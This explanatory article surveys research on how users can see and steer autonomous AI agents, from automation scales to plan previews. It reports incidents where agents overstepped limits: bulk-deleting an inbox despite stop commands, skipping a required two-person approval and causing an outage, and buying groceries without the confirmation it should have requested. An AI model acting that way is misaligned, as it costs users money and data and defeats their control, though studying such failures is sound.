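# Controllability and transparency of AI agents that work without step-by-step user input

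## What it means to see and control software that acts alone

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that uses tools to pursue a user's goal over several steps. The tools change files, bookings, accounts, and other people's inboxes. The user supplies the goal and the agent chooses the steps, an arrangement researchers call delegation. For most of the history of personal computing, the user carried out each step and saw its result before taking the next.

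An agent can turn one short request into dozens of actions, sometimes thousands, before its user checks on it. How well the user can oversee that work depends on the agent's transparency and controllability. *Transparency* is the user's ability to learn what the agent is doing, has done and will do next, and why. *Controllability* is the user's ability to limit, redirect, stop and reverse what it does. Engineers and psychologists worked on both for undersea robots in the 1970s, and much of today's vocabulary comes from that work.

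### One run of an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in an ordinary program that sends it the user's request and a list of available tools. The model answers with either text for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run one tool with particular inputs, such as a search for flights to Lisbon on Tuesday. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the model's earlier input, and queries the model again. This loop continues until the model answers without a tool call or something outside the model stops it, such as a spending limit or a user pressing stop. Every action must pass through the surrounding program, so designers can put displays, rules and buttons there.

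Suppose a user types: "Move my Lisbon trip one day earlier and keep the extra cost under €150." A plausible run looks like this.

| Stage of the run | What the user could see | What the user could change |
|---|---|---|
| Request: the user types the sentence | Which accounts and cards the agent can reach | The wording, the budget, the accounts |
| Plan: find a Tuesday flight, change the booking, move the hotel, tell the colleague who is meeting the plane | The list of steps, if the product displays it before work starts | Any step, or a missing condition such as "no departures before nine" |
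| Tool call: search for flights | The dates and airports in the search | A wrong date, at no cost |
| Result: three flights come back | The same three flights, or only a "working" sign | The choice among them |
| Decision: the agent picks the cheapest, a non-refundable fare at €120 extra | The choice and the agent's stated reason | The choice, until the payment goes through |
| Tool call: pay for the flight | A request for approval, or a line in a log afterwards | Allow or refuse beforehand; almost nothing afterwards |
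| Next result and decision: the hotel asks €70 to change the dates, and the agent accepts | The fee, and a running total of €190 | Refuse the fee, or raise the budget |
| Tool call: email the colleague | The draft, or only the sent message | The text, until it goes out |
| Report: "Your trip now starts on Tuesday" | The report, and the record of actions if the product keeps one | Whatever is still refundable |

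Few products would offer everything in the two right-hand columns. The same model could arrange the same trip with every row available to the user, or with only the first and last. The record of actions and results, which developers call the trace, may sit in a file that the user never opens. The options in the right-hand column also become more limited as the run goes on. Changing the flight is free until the payment goes through and costs €120 immediately afterwards.

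### Seeing without steering, and steering without seeing

A person can operate a device's controls without knowing what they do. The psychologist Donald Norman gave his own refrigerator as an example in *Cognitive Engineering* (1986). It had one dial labelled "freezer" and another labelled "fresh food", but only one cooling mechanism and, he suspected, one thermostat, and the dials interacted. The instructions were to wait 24 hours for the temperature to settle, by which time he had forgotten what he had changed, so he could rarely tell what his adjustments had done.

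*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. In one incident, a user asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. A stop button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. In another incident, an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw began deleting a Gmail inbox in bulk. The user knew what was going wrong, but repeated commands to stop did not halt the agent.

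Wang and colleagues treat "limited visibility" and "insufficient control" as separate failures. They count 38 incidents under the first and 81 under the second, though one incident can fall under several headings. They warn that the counts describe the public record, not how often these failures happen. The visibility count is probably less reliable, since people rarely report problems they didn't notice.

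Transparency and controllability can fail together. *Designing The Internet of Agents* (Scibelli, Gonzalez Papaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical user who asks a system of several specialised agents for a five-day itinerary. A booking agent reserves a hotel. A budget agent then cancels the reservation and books a cheaper hotel, while a calendar agent arranges meetings around the original one. No single agent has done anything absurd, but the user gets no explanation and cannot roll the changes back.

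### The two gulfs

Norman's refrigerator example is part of his general account of why machines are hard to use. People think of their goals in their own terms ("keep the milk cold"), which don't directly match a machine's states and mechanisms, and Norman named two gaps between them. The *gulf of execution* is the difference between what a user wants and what the controls allow. The *gulf of evaluation* is the difference between what the system did and what the user can tell about it.

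Norman divided a user's interaction with a system into seven approximate stages. The user sets a goal, forms an intention, works out a sequence of actions and carries it out. The user then perceives the new state of the system, interprets it and compares it with the goal. Someone rebooking a flight by hand goes through all seven stages on every page of the airline's website.

The gulf of execution can widen even though an agent works out the actions and carries them out for the user. *Texterial* (2026), a study of writing with language models, draws on earlier work by Subramonyam and colleagues to explain why. Users often do not know what the model can do, and an instruction in free text is harder to specify than a choice among buttons. In the Lisbon request, for example, the user may have meant the €150 limit to cover the whole trip, and the agent may have applied it to the flight alone.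 This ambiguity would hardly arise on a booking site, because the user would see each price separately and decide.

It also becomes harder for users to understand what the software has done. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes an operator who wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising. If the meter shows only the current level, the operator has to remember earlier readings and work out the rate. A second display that shows the rate removes that work. A log of forty tool calls presents a similar problem, since the user has to search it to find the total extra cost of a trip. One line reading "€190 extra, €120 of it non-refundable" would be shorter and more transparent.

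Delay makes things worse, because by the time a result arrives the user may no longer remember the intention or the actions behind it. Norman raised this concern about people who had chosen the actions themselves. A user returning to a finished agent run did not choose the agent's actions, so they have no memory of choosing them to draw on.

Hutchins and colleagues contrasted direct manipulation interfaces, where people act on visible objects, with conversational interfaces, where people use language to act on a world they cannot see. In a conversation, the user works only with sentences about the objects. If an agent reports, "Your trip now starts on Tuesday," the user cannot tell from that sentence alone whether it is true.

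Less automation is not always better. Norman described "overautomation", which turns the user into a passive observer, but he added that people also feel out of control when a system has too little power, because they have to do so much of the work themselves.

### Autonomy as a setting

For questions of control, an agent's autonomy is better defined as how much it does between two points at which the user is involved. People often use the word instead for an ability that grows with each new model. Wang and colleagues use a definition similar to the first and argue that it explains what a person can still do when something fails. A misunderstanding about the budget takes one click to correct if the Lisbon agent pauses before each payment, but costs €70 or more if it pauses only at the end.

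*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as partly a decision that developers make. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action, while a weak agent can have high autonomy. The paper also separates autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on the available tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has dozens of tools but keeps asking for feedback has low autonomy and high agency.

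Capability still affects how much autonomy it is wise to give an agent, even though the deployment determines how much it has. For example, it makes little sense to leave an agent alone for an hour with work that it gets wrong in the first five minutes.

### Scales of automation

Attempts to put numbers on this go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its scale has ten levels. In the wording that most later work repeats, the computer offers no help at level 1 and suggests one course of action at level 4. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto. From level 7 on, the computer acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level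 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

Levels 5 and 6 of the scale differ in what the person can prevent, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person gets to know. The owner of the photographs could no longer see the work while it was still going on, although putting control and visibility on one scale suggests that people lose control first and visibility later.

A single number also can't show that parts of one task are automated to different degrees. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. An agent could search every airline and rank the results by itself (high on the first two), leave the choice of flight to the user (low on the third), and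 then make the booking (high on the fourth). The paper also stresses that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A user who checks an agent's choice of flight instead of choosing one is doing a different job, and may be worse at it.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued that high levels of automation and human control can coexist. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) presents his argument alongside the four functions. An agent that did everything in the Lisbon example by itself, but placed a free 24-hour hold on each booking before paying, would be a modest example of this combination.

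Feng and colleagues proposed a five-level scale for language-model agents and named each level after the role left to the user. They illustrated the levels with the same agent, tools and request, which was for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

- **Operator (level 1).** The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code.
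- **Collaborator (level 2).** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- **Consultant (level 3).** The agent leads and asks for preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to edit the output or take over by hand.
- **Approver (level 4).** The agent displays its plan for information only. It comes back for passwords, for obstacles it cannot get past, and for approval of consequential actions.
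- **Observer (level 5).** The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The top level is designed to give users transparency but almost no control. The difference between levels 3 and 4 is subtler and probably matters more in practice. The level 3 agent asks what the user wants from the report, while the level 4 agent has already chosen a casual document in bullet points and asks the user to approve it.

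Other current scales measure something else. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, adapted from the levels of driving automation, which runs from a system that can perform a single automated task to one that performs all tasks without oversight. The scale combines the range of a system's abilities with the amount of supervision, so a high score could come from either. The user roles are more useful to someone who wants to know what they will be able to do when the agent goes wrong. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) also uses these roles to help sort a company's agents by risk.

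### What the scales leave out

The largest omission from an autonomy scale based on the user's role is what the agent can access and change. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adds a second axis for this. It runs from agents that only reason over the text they are given, through agents that can read outside sources, to agents that submit final filings or make payments. A fully autonomous agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries to an internal page is at the top of the first axis but in the middle of the second, because the worst it can do is write a bad summary. An equally autonomous agent that files contracts can do more harm, though the user's role is "observer" in both cases.

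Safin and Balta also point out that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action itself, regardless of who approved it. For example, a non-refundable fare is still non-refundable if the user clicked "allow" before the agent bought it.

A person's role in practice may also differ from their formal role. Amazon's Kiro agent, for example, knocked out a cloud service in mainland China for about thirteen hours. Two people normally had to approve any change to a live system, but the agent was working with an engineer's broad permissions and skipped that step. The company's rules made people approvers, but they were not even observers of that change. A scale based on "the user" also leaves out the customers who lost the service, since they had never dealt with the agent.

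Low autonomy does not guarantee safety. Wang and colleagues found all 12 kinds of failure at both low and high autonomy, though the form of each differed between the two. They sorted incidents into only these two bands because news reports rarely record whether an agent needed approval or was running in the background. Their evidence therefore cannot show whether it is safer for the user to act as a consultant or as an approver, which is the kind of choice designers face.

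Finally, the role names don't indicate how much an agent does before it contacts the user. A level 4 approver may hear from an agent after three actions or after three hundred. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in interactive sessions up to April 2026, the company's coding agent took about ten actions per user prompt on average, and sometimes over 100. The average excludes non-interactive use, a substantial share of the total, and models have improved since. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The agent may need far less time, so a user can return from lunch to find that it has made as many decisions as a person would in a day.

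## Which principles of direct manipulation still work

Most software that people operate by hand follows principles that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman described in the early 1980s. He coined the name *direct manipulation* in 1982 for what he saw in programs that were already successful. Shneiderman, in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, gives three principles:

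- The objects the user cares about, and the actions available on them, stay in view.
- The user points, drags or presses labelled buttons, and does not have to compose commands in a complex syntax.
- Operations are quick, small and reversible, and the user sees their effect at once.

Dragging a file into a folder follows all three principles. The file and the folder are both on the screen, the user drags the file onto the folder, and the file appears there. If it was the wrong folder, the user can drag the file back.

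According to Shneiderman, this works because actions on the screen are close to the task itself. Someone tidying files can think about the files without translating each wish into a command. Every action has a visible result, so users learn what it does by trying it, which makes the software comprehensible. The software is predictable because the same action does the same thing next time. Each step is also small and easy to undo, so users can change direction when they see the work going wrong, which is a large part of what makes the software controllable.

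One of Shneiderman's demonstrations, FilmFinder, displayed about 1,500 films as coloured dots arranged by year and popularity. Users moved sliders to narrow the selection, and the display changed within a tenth of a second. He used the same technique to plot 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long they had waited for a decision on their treatment. The plot showed that many had waited longer than the 25 days the rules allowed. It also showed odd lines of yellow dots, which looked like a bug but were drug arrests made in one county on one day. Shneiderman thought it would be hard to program an agent to look for everything a person might notice in such a picture.

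### The 1997 debate

Pattie Maes, who led the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory, thought people would need such agents anyway. She and Shneiderman debated the question at two conferences, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) reproduces excerpts from the debates.

Her agents were modest by present standards. One, Letizia, looked ahead through the links on a web page for anything its user might like. Another, Kasbah, bought and sold second-hand goods. A user could tell a Kasbah agent to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9 and keep trying for two months.

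Maes argued that computing had outgrown direct manipulation. Twenty years earlier, everything in a computer was there because its user had put it there, whereas the web was enormous, had no overall structure and changed constantly. Most users were no longer trained professionals, and many could not program a video recorder. They also had more and more to keep track of, and would eventually have to delegate. There was also some work Maes simply did not want to do. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still take it to a mechanic, and she accepted that this meant giving up control over the details.

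Shneiderman's main concern was responsibility. People can answer for their decisions when they can see their options, choose among them and see the result. He thought that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents undermined this by suggesting that the computer was responsible, even though programmers or operators cause computer failures. He also doubted that software could work out what people want from vague statements. He pointed to aircraft cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators tend to switch off automatic systems they cannot predict, even when those systems might have helped them.

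An accident during one debate with Maes illustrated Shneiderman's point about responsibility. A colleague was photographing the event with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which Maes suggested was a kind of agent. Almost every picture came out blurred because the camera focused on a poster behind the speakers, at the centre of the frame. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, and thought the photographer and the manufacturer might each share the blame. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents but did not see why this was harder for agents than for other software.

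Maes and Shneiderman were closer than the title of their debate suggests. In a written statement for one of the conferences, published in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), Maes had predicted that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation". But on stage she called the two approaches complementary, because users would still need a good interface to the underlying application and a way to bypass the agent. She named understanding and control as the conditions for success, and Shneiderman said he might have written her last slide himself. He conceded "half a point" on adaptive software, which could adapt below the surface as long as the part that users dealt with stayed predictable, just as a car starts when the driver turns the key, whatever the engine's computer is adjusting.

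Both positions are harder to apply to today's agents. Maes deliberately chose tasks in which a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, would do little harm, because she expected agents to be very hard to get completely right. Current agents buy things and delete them, so their mistakes can do more harm. Shneiderman's compromise works for an engine because drivers don't care about the fuel mixture, but travellers do care whether a fare is refundable, so an agent that chooses a non-refundable one "below the surface" has made a decision its user wanted to make.

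The old problems also persist in commercial products. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) tested current agents with real users on the kinds of tasks companies advertise them for, and found usability barriers that limit delegation and oversight.

### What delegation takes away

Each principle depended on something that was true of software people operated by hand.

| Principle | What it relied on | What removes that basis | What is left |
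|---|---|---|---|
| Visible objects | The relevant things fit on a screen, and the user is looking at it | Hidden steps in several accounts and services; the user's absence | A display of what the agent has changed or is about to change |
| Physical action in place of syntax | A limited set of actions, each with its own control | Open-ended requests in ambiguous language | Controls for settings the designer can foresee; pointing at a result to correct it |
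| Quick, small steps with immediate results | The user starts each step and sees its effect before the next | Delay, and many steps for each request | A preview or pause before the steps that matter |
| Reversible operations | The system holds the earlier state and can restore it | Effects on other people and companies | Exact restoration of files and other things the system controls |

**Visible objects.** Even ordinary software shows most things indirectly. *The Xerox Star*, a retrospective on an early office computer, notes that in a drawing program the picture on the screen is what the user is working on, whereas a database or file manager shows only a representation of the data or files. An agent that reports in sentences adds another layer between users and what they are working on.

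Displaying every action an agent takes does not restore what direct manipulation gave the user. FilmFinder's dots were readable because each one stood for a film, whereas an agent's trace mixes searches, page loads, failed attempts and payments. Even a good summary of the trace helps only if the user reads it and notices what is wrong. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which draws on Reddit reports of failed delegation and a scenario-based study, warns that visibility alone does not ensure effective oversight.

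**Physical action in place of syntax.** Language models have removed most of the syntax. In 1997 Shneiderman listed several failed products to support his view that natural language was not a success. A year earlier, the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen and Don Gentner had predicted that language would replace pointing. In *Predicting the AI Interface 30 Years Ago*, Nielsen (2026) gives that prediction 95 out of 100. He admits to a conflict of interest in grading himself, but the score seems fair.

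But buttons and menus also showed users what was possible, which an empty text box does not. Shneiderman (2026), in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, gives the example of ChatGPT's 25 built-in styles, which most users never ask for because they don't know about them. He proposes keeping the text box and adding a panel of checkboxes for the goal, style, tone and format. He includes a mock-up but no user test. Chirag Shah, a researcher he discussed the idea with, suggested a competition to build a search interface that is measurably better for learning than a blank prompt.

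A panel would help with the parts of a task that designers can foresee. In the Lisbon request, it could have held the budget, the dates and a rule against departures before nine, and required the user to specify whether the €150 covered the hotel. But it could not list everything that might come up, and people use agents partly to handle what designers did not foresee. Nielsen sensibly suggests using language for large leaps ("plan a week in Kyoto"), examples for qualities that are hard to name, and pointing for local corrections to "this paragraph, that number".

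Delegation probably does the most damage to the principle of **quick, small steps with immediate results**. A wrong drag of the mouse wastes only a second, but a wrong assumption early in an agent's run can shape everything it does afterwards, and the user may be away for all of it. Nielsen mentions coding agents that work for 20 minutes while their users do something else.

Designers can still keep the steps small where an error would be serious. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that nearly all of them were dissatisfied with one task and traced this to a single design choice, having the agent send an email without showing it first. The paper concludes that a preview matters most between preparing an action and carrying it out. An agent could therefore search for flights, compare them and draft the message to the colleague in one go, then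 show its work before paying or sending. The finding concerns how students felt about one task, so it doesn't show how many mistakes a preview would have caught.

**Reversible operations.** Users can still restore an earlier version of a file after an agent has edited it, if that version was saved, but they cannot undo an email that a colleague has already read. *When Direct Manipulation Becomes a Guess* (Mishra, 2026) describes a further problem in software built on language models, where an "undo" button may make the model generate the earlier version again, and the result may be different.

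Mishra argues more broadly that familiar controls can mislead people when a model sits behind them. Users expect a slider to do the same thing each time and to affect only the thing it is attached to. With a model, the same movement can give a different result the next time, and a small gesture can change things throughout a project. Mishra proposes a "scope halo" that highlights everything a command would affect before it runs, with a second confirmation if the effects are larger than the gesture implies. The argument is about visualisation software and has no experiment behind it, but it is still a good reason not to assume that familiar buttons will make an agent as predictable as older software.

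### Eighteen guidelines for software that guesses

Between Maes's agents and today's, most people encountered AI in software that guessed what they wanted, such as recommendations, email filters and autocomplete. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld et al., 2019) noted that these products already broke two established usability principles. They were inconsistent, since the same input could produce different results after an update or for a different user. They also made errors too often for designers to reliably prevent them.

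The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, gathered 168 recommendations from products, articles and academic papers. They merged these into 20 guidelines, tested them on 13 products or features, and cut the list to 18. They then asked 49 design practitioners to check 20 popular products against the guidelines. The practitioners found 313 cases in which a product followed a guideline and 277 in which it violated one. Explaining why the system did something was among the most frequently violated guidelines, despite a large body of research on explanations.

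| When it applies | The guidelines, in brief | What changes when the system acts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Initially | Make clear what the system can do, and how well | The answer depends on which accounts and tools the user has connected |
| During interaction | Choose the right time to act or interrupt; show relevant information; match social norms; mitigate social biases | The user may be absent for most of the interaction |
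| When wrong | Make the system easy to invoke, to dismiss and to correct; do less when in doubt; make clear why it did what it did | The error may already have cost money or reached other people |
| Over time | Remember recent interactions; learn from the user's behaviour; change cautiously; invite specific feedback; convey the consequences of the user's actions; provide global controls; announce changes | Access that the user granted for one task may remain available for the next |

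The guidelines link direct manipulation to delegation, and eight of them match principles that Eric Horvitz, a co-author, proposed in 1999 for combining the two. But the products in the study mostly made suggestions. One practitioner said a shopping site satisfied the guideline on dismissal because its recommendations were easy to scroll past. Users can't dismiss a purchase this way once an agent has made it.

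Early candidates for the list included "informing the user when to take control" and falling back to a human where appropriate. The team found few examples of either in products of the time and merged both into the guideline about doing less when in doubt. They would deserve separate guidelines for an agent with access to a bank card.

*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) argues that guidance from before language models still holds, because it reflects the relationship between people and agents rather than how the agents work. If so, the guidance becomes more important as agents become more capable. Wang and colleagues are more doubtful, observing that mainstream guidance assumes a user who judges one output at a time, while someone who delegates is present only occasionally.

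The aims of the guidelines seem to carry over, though designers often have to meet them in new ways. *Assistant or Actor?* extends the guideline that a system should make clear what it can do. It recommends that an agent's interface separate "here is my analysis" from "I am now executing this action", and show a preview and ask for confirmation only for the second. Cohoon (2026), a user experience researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, similarly adapts usability advice from 1990. "Clearly marked exits" becomes a stop button, and helping users foresee consequences becomes a display of the exact lines of code an agent proposes to change.

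### Why coding agents work in the terminal

Programmers often see those lines in a terminal, a text window for typing commands and reading replies. Direct manipulation replaced this kind of interface for most people, so its return is slightly at odds with the theory.

*Terminal Is All You Need* (De Masi, 2026) gives three reasons for the terminal's return. Language models read and write text, as terminals do, so an agent doesn't have to interpret pictures of a screen before acting. Users can type requests in ordinary language, so they no longer need to memorise commands. And the agent's actions appear in the same medium as the user's requests. In De Masi's example, a user types a request to fix a login bug. The agent names the file it is reading, displays the two lines it proposes to add and asks whether to apply them. When the user agrees, it saves the file, runs the tests and reports that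 all 14 passed. The request, the proposed change, the approval and the record are all in one stream of text, in the order they happened.

An agent that clicks through a graphical program offers less of this by default. The user may see windows open and fields fill up, but has no record to inspect afterwards unless designers add one. De Masi also cites a success rate of about 12% for agents that operate graphical screens, compared with 72% for people. That figure dates from 2024 and no longer describes current models, so the main argument for text is now that it lets users see more of what the agent does.

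Agents might do well in terminals for other reasons too. Code is already text, programmers can read it, automated tests catch some of the errors, and version control can restore earlier files. For code, the terminal satisfies Shneiderman's first principle fairly well, because the text on the screen is the object of interest. A hotel booking is different, and its closest equivalent to the terminal might be an itinerary that the user and the agent both edit, with each proposed change marked.

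De Masi's claim about low barriers also applies better to making requests than to checking the agent's work. Someone who types a plain request to reorganise a program's login code still has to judge the commands that follow, and ordinary language doesn't help with that. De Masi accepts that the argument comes mainly from software development and that spatial or visual work will need other media. The paper reports no experiment but proposes one in which the same people would oversee a task through a readable text stream and through an opaque replay of the screen, so that researchers could compare how well people intervened with each.

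### What the incident record adds

Public reports of failures offer a rough check on all this. Wang and colleagues analysed 695 incidents from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched the collections by product name, tag and title, removed duplicates and read the linked sources for 950 candidates. They excluded 255 of these, mostly because the system was not an agent or the harm did not arise in its interaction with people.

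They built their categories from the incidents, revised them over more than sixteen rounds, and grouped them by stages adapted from Amershi and colleagues. Two researchers then independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed closely. An incident counts as low autonomy if a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and as high autonomy if the agent took the lead. 453 incidents were low autonomy and 242 were high.

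| Type of failure | Total | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **During the interaction** | | | |
| Unclear agent role | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear origin of information | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| **When something is wrong** | | | |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 114 | 38 |
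| No timely intervention | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention or handoff | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| **Over time** | | | |
| Behaviour drifts from its role | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Delegated authority spreads | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 49 | 5 |

The categories overlap, so their totals add up to more than 695. The largest is boundary violation, in which an agent goes beyond what its user asked. Direct manipulation had no stated principle against this, but it gave people some protection because dragging one file moves only that file, whereas an agent decides for itself what a request covers.

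All 12 types occur at both low and high autonomy, but in different forms. When visibility failed at low autonomy, the user had usually missed one action or setting. At high autonomy, the user could lose track of all the work, including instructions still waiting to run. Control failed at low autonomy mostly because the system ignored corrections made in conversation. At high autonomy, users often had only an off switch and rules they had set beforehand, which the agent might not follow.

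Lack of time to intervene is the failure most concentrated in high-autonomy systems, which account for 54 of its 60 cases. That fits the loss of small, visible steps. But Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences between these counts, which cover only publicly reported failures. Many of the low-autonomy cases involve chatbots that only replied. The incidents also span 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones are mostly from the later years, so comparing the two groups partly means comparing old products with new ones.

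The search also missed some incidents. The researchers checked 280 of the records it had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, though none needed a new category. This is limited evidence that the categories are complete, because they were developed from mostly low-autonomy cases, and the researchers acknowledge that a collection weighted towards autonomous agents might have produced different ones. To isolate the effect of autonomy, they recommend keeping the model and the task fixed, changing only how the agent is deployed, and checking whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure.

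## Agreeing on the goal and the plan before work starts

In early 2025 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that works in its own web browser. He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. He also logged it in to some grocery delivery services, without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer.

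A few minutes later, his phone alerted him to a purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, according to his Washington Post column, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Delivery, service, a priority fee, a tip and a bag made up the rest of the bill, which AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* lists as $31.43.

Fowler didn't say whether "cheapest" meant the price of the eggs or the total including delivery. He also didn't say which shops to try, whether to buy extra eggs to reach a minimum order, or whether to pay for faster delivery. But he had asked Operator only to find eggs, and OpenAI agreed that Operator should have asked for confirmation before paying. So Operator guessed badly about what he hadn't specified and also ignored a limit. Agreeing on a plan first helps much more with the first problem than the second.

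### How an agent fills the gaps

A tool call needs specific values. To order groceries, an agent must name a shop, an item, a quantity and a delivery time, so it has to ask about whatever the user left out or choose for itself. Models often choose without asking. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites research showing that language models ask fewer clarifying questions than people do and often leave ambiguities unresolved. The choices can also change with a new model or a slightly different prompt, so users can't count on an agent to choose as it did before.

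Longer requests only help with the gaps that users know about. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested a side panel called Sidecar that lists an agent's decisions while it works. Sixteen people prototyped a web application or generated a video, with and without the panel. The panel helped them notice things they had never specified and would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product. It also increased their mental workload, partly because they had to work out how its suggestions related to what the agent was doing.

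A plan preview shows users the agent's intended steps before it acts, which can expose some of these decisions earlier. It also gives users an option between letting an agent run to the end and approving every step, the two choices that Wang and colleagues say practitioners often face.

### From a request to an accepted plan

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe an open-source research prototype from Microsoft in which one model, the Orchestrator, directs other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. Its planning works as follows:

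1. The Orchestrator decides whether the request is clear enough, and asks the user a question if it isn't.
2. It drafts a plan in ordinary language. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. For a table of recent papers on some subject, the web agent searches for the papers and the coding agent then builds the file.
3. The user rewrites steps directly, asks for changes in the chat, or requests a new plan. The Orchestrator works the changes into a new version and shows it again, until the user accepts.
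4. During the work, the Orchestrator keeps track of the current step. It repeatedly judges whether that step is complete, whether the plan still works, and which agent should do what next. If the plan no longer works, it drafts another and asks the user to approve it.

The user's edits influence later actions because the Orchestrator consults the revised plan as it works. A plan constrains the agent less than a rule enforced by software would, since the model can misread a step or give it too little weight. Twelve people tried Magentic-UI on three tasks at once, and many edited the plans, mostly to add personal preferences. Four said it followed plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it had not incorporated their edits.

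Replanning also depends on the agent noticing that something has gone wrong. In a set of browser puzzles that reveal a password when solved, Magentic-UI replanned in 52.9% of tasks, roughly as often as it failed. Most everyday tasks don't give such a clear sign of success. When one participant asked about annual passes for the Seattle Aquarium, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State and looked up the wrong prices. No step had failed, so the agent had no obvious reason to replan.

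Mozannar and colleagues also tested the system with language models simulating users. With a simulated user that had notes on how to solve each task, success on 162 research questions rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. This gain does not measure the value of planning alone, because the simulated user also helped during the work and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. The agents ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, so the size of the gain may differ with newer models.

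### The egg order with a plan

Suppose Operator had shown Fowler this plan before it started:

1. Search grocery delivery sites for a dozen eggs.
2. Choose the cheapest.
3. Order them for delivery to the user's address.

He might have changed step 2 to "Compare the full cost at checkout, including fees, tip and any minimum order" and step 3 to "Show me the three cheapest options and stop. Do not order."

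The first edit stops the agent from ranking shops by egg price alone, since the other charges came to more than $18 on the real order. The second removes a purchase that Fowler never wanted, and he could have caught both mistakes by reading three lines.

But neither edit ensures that the agent reads the checkout page correctly. Operator wrongly reported the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's screen obscured some of the fees. An agent that makes this mistake can follow the revised plan exactly and still recommend the wrong shop. The agent could also ignore "Do not order", just as Operator failed to ask for the confirmation that OpenAI required. The saved credit cards would remain available, because editing a plan does not change the agent's access.

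Operator might also have first proposed a good plan, such as to search, compare and report back. Fowler would have had good reason to accept it, and he would still have had no warning of the purchase.

### Planning and working in turns

Fowler could not have known in advance that the $5.99 eggs came with a minimum order. Many decisions come up only after the agent has found something, which is a problem for any design that finishes planning before work starts. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets scientific researchers move back and forth between planning and carrying out the plan.

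Cocoa works inside a document editor. A researcher highlights a question in their project notes, and the agent proposes several plans. The researcher picks one, edits its steps and assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. They can then run the whole plan at once or one step at a time. The agent stops at any step assigned to the researcher.

Users can also edit the result of a step. If the agent finds twelve papers, the researcher can delete two irrelevant ones and add one that the agent missed, and the next step uses the corrected list. When someone changes a step so much that the later steps no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces those with new suggestions. Some participants wanted to keep the old steps for reference, which seems reasonable, since they may contain work the participants still need.

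Sixteen researchers used tasks from their own projects to compare Cocoa with a chat window that ran the same underlying agent. Their median rating for ease of steering was 4 out of 5 with Cocoa and 3 with chat. They found the two about equally easy to use, and there was no significant difference in how useful they found the results. With Cocoa, they edited about a third of the steps, reassigned 17%, and spent 34% of the session just inspecting output, compared with 54% with chat.

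The chat window had neither an editable plan nor editable results, so this comparison cannot show which one made steering easier. The participants' comments suggest that having both mattered, because participants often changed the plan after seeing what a step had produced.

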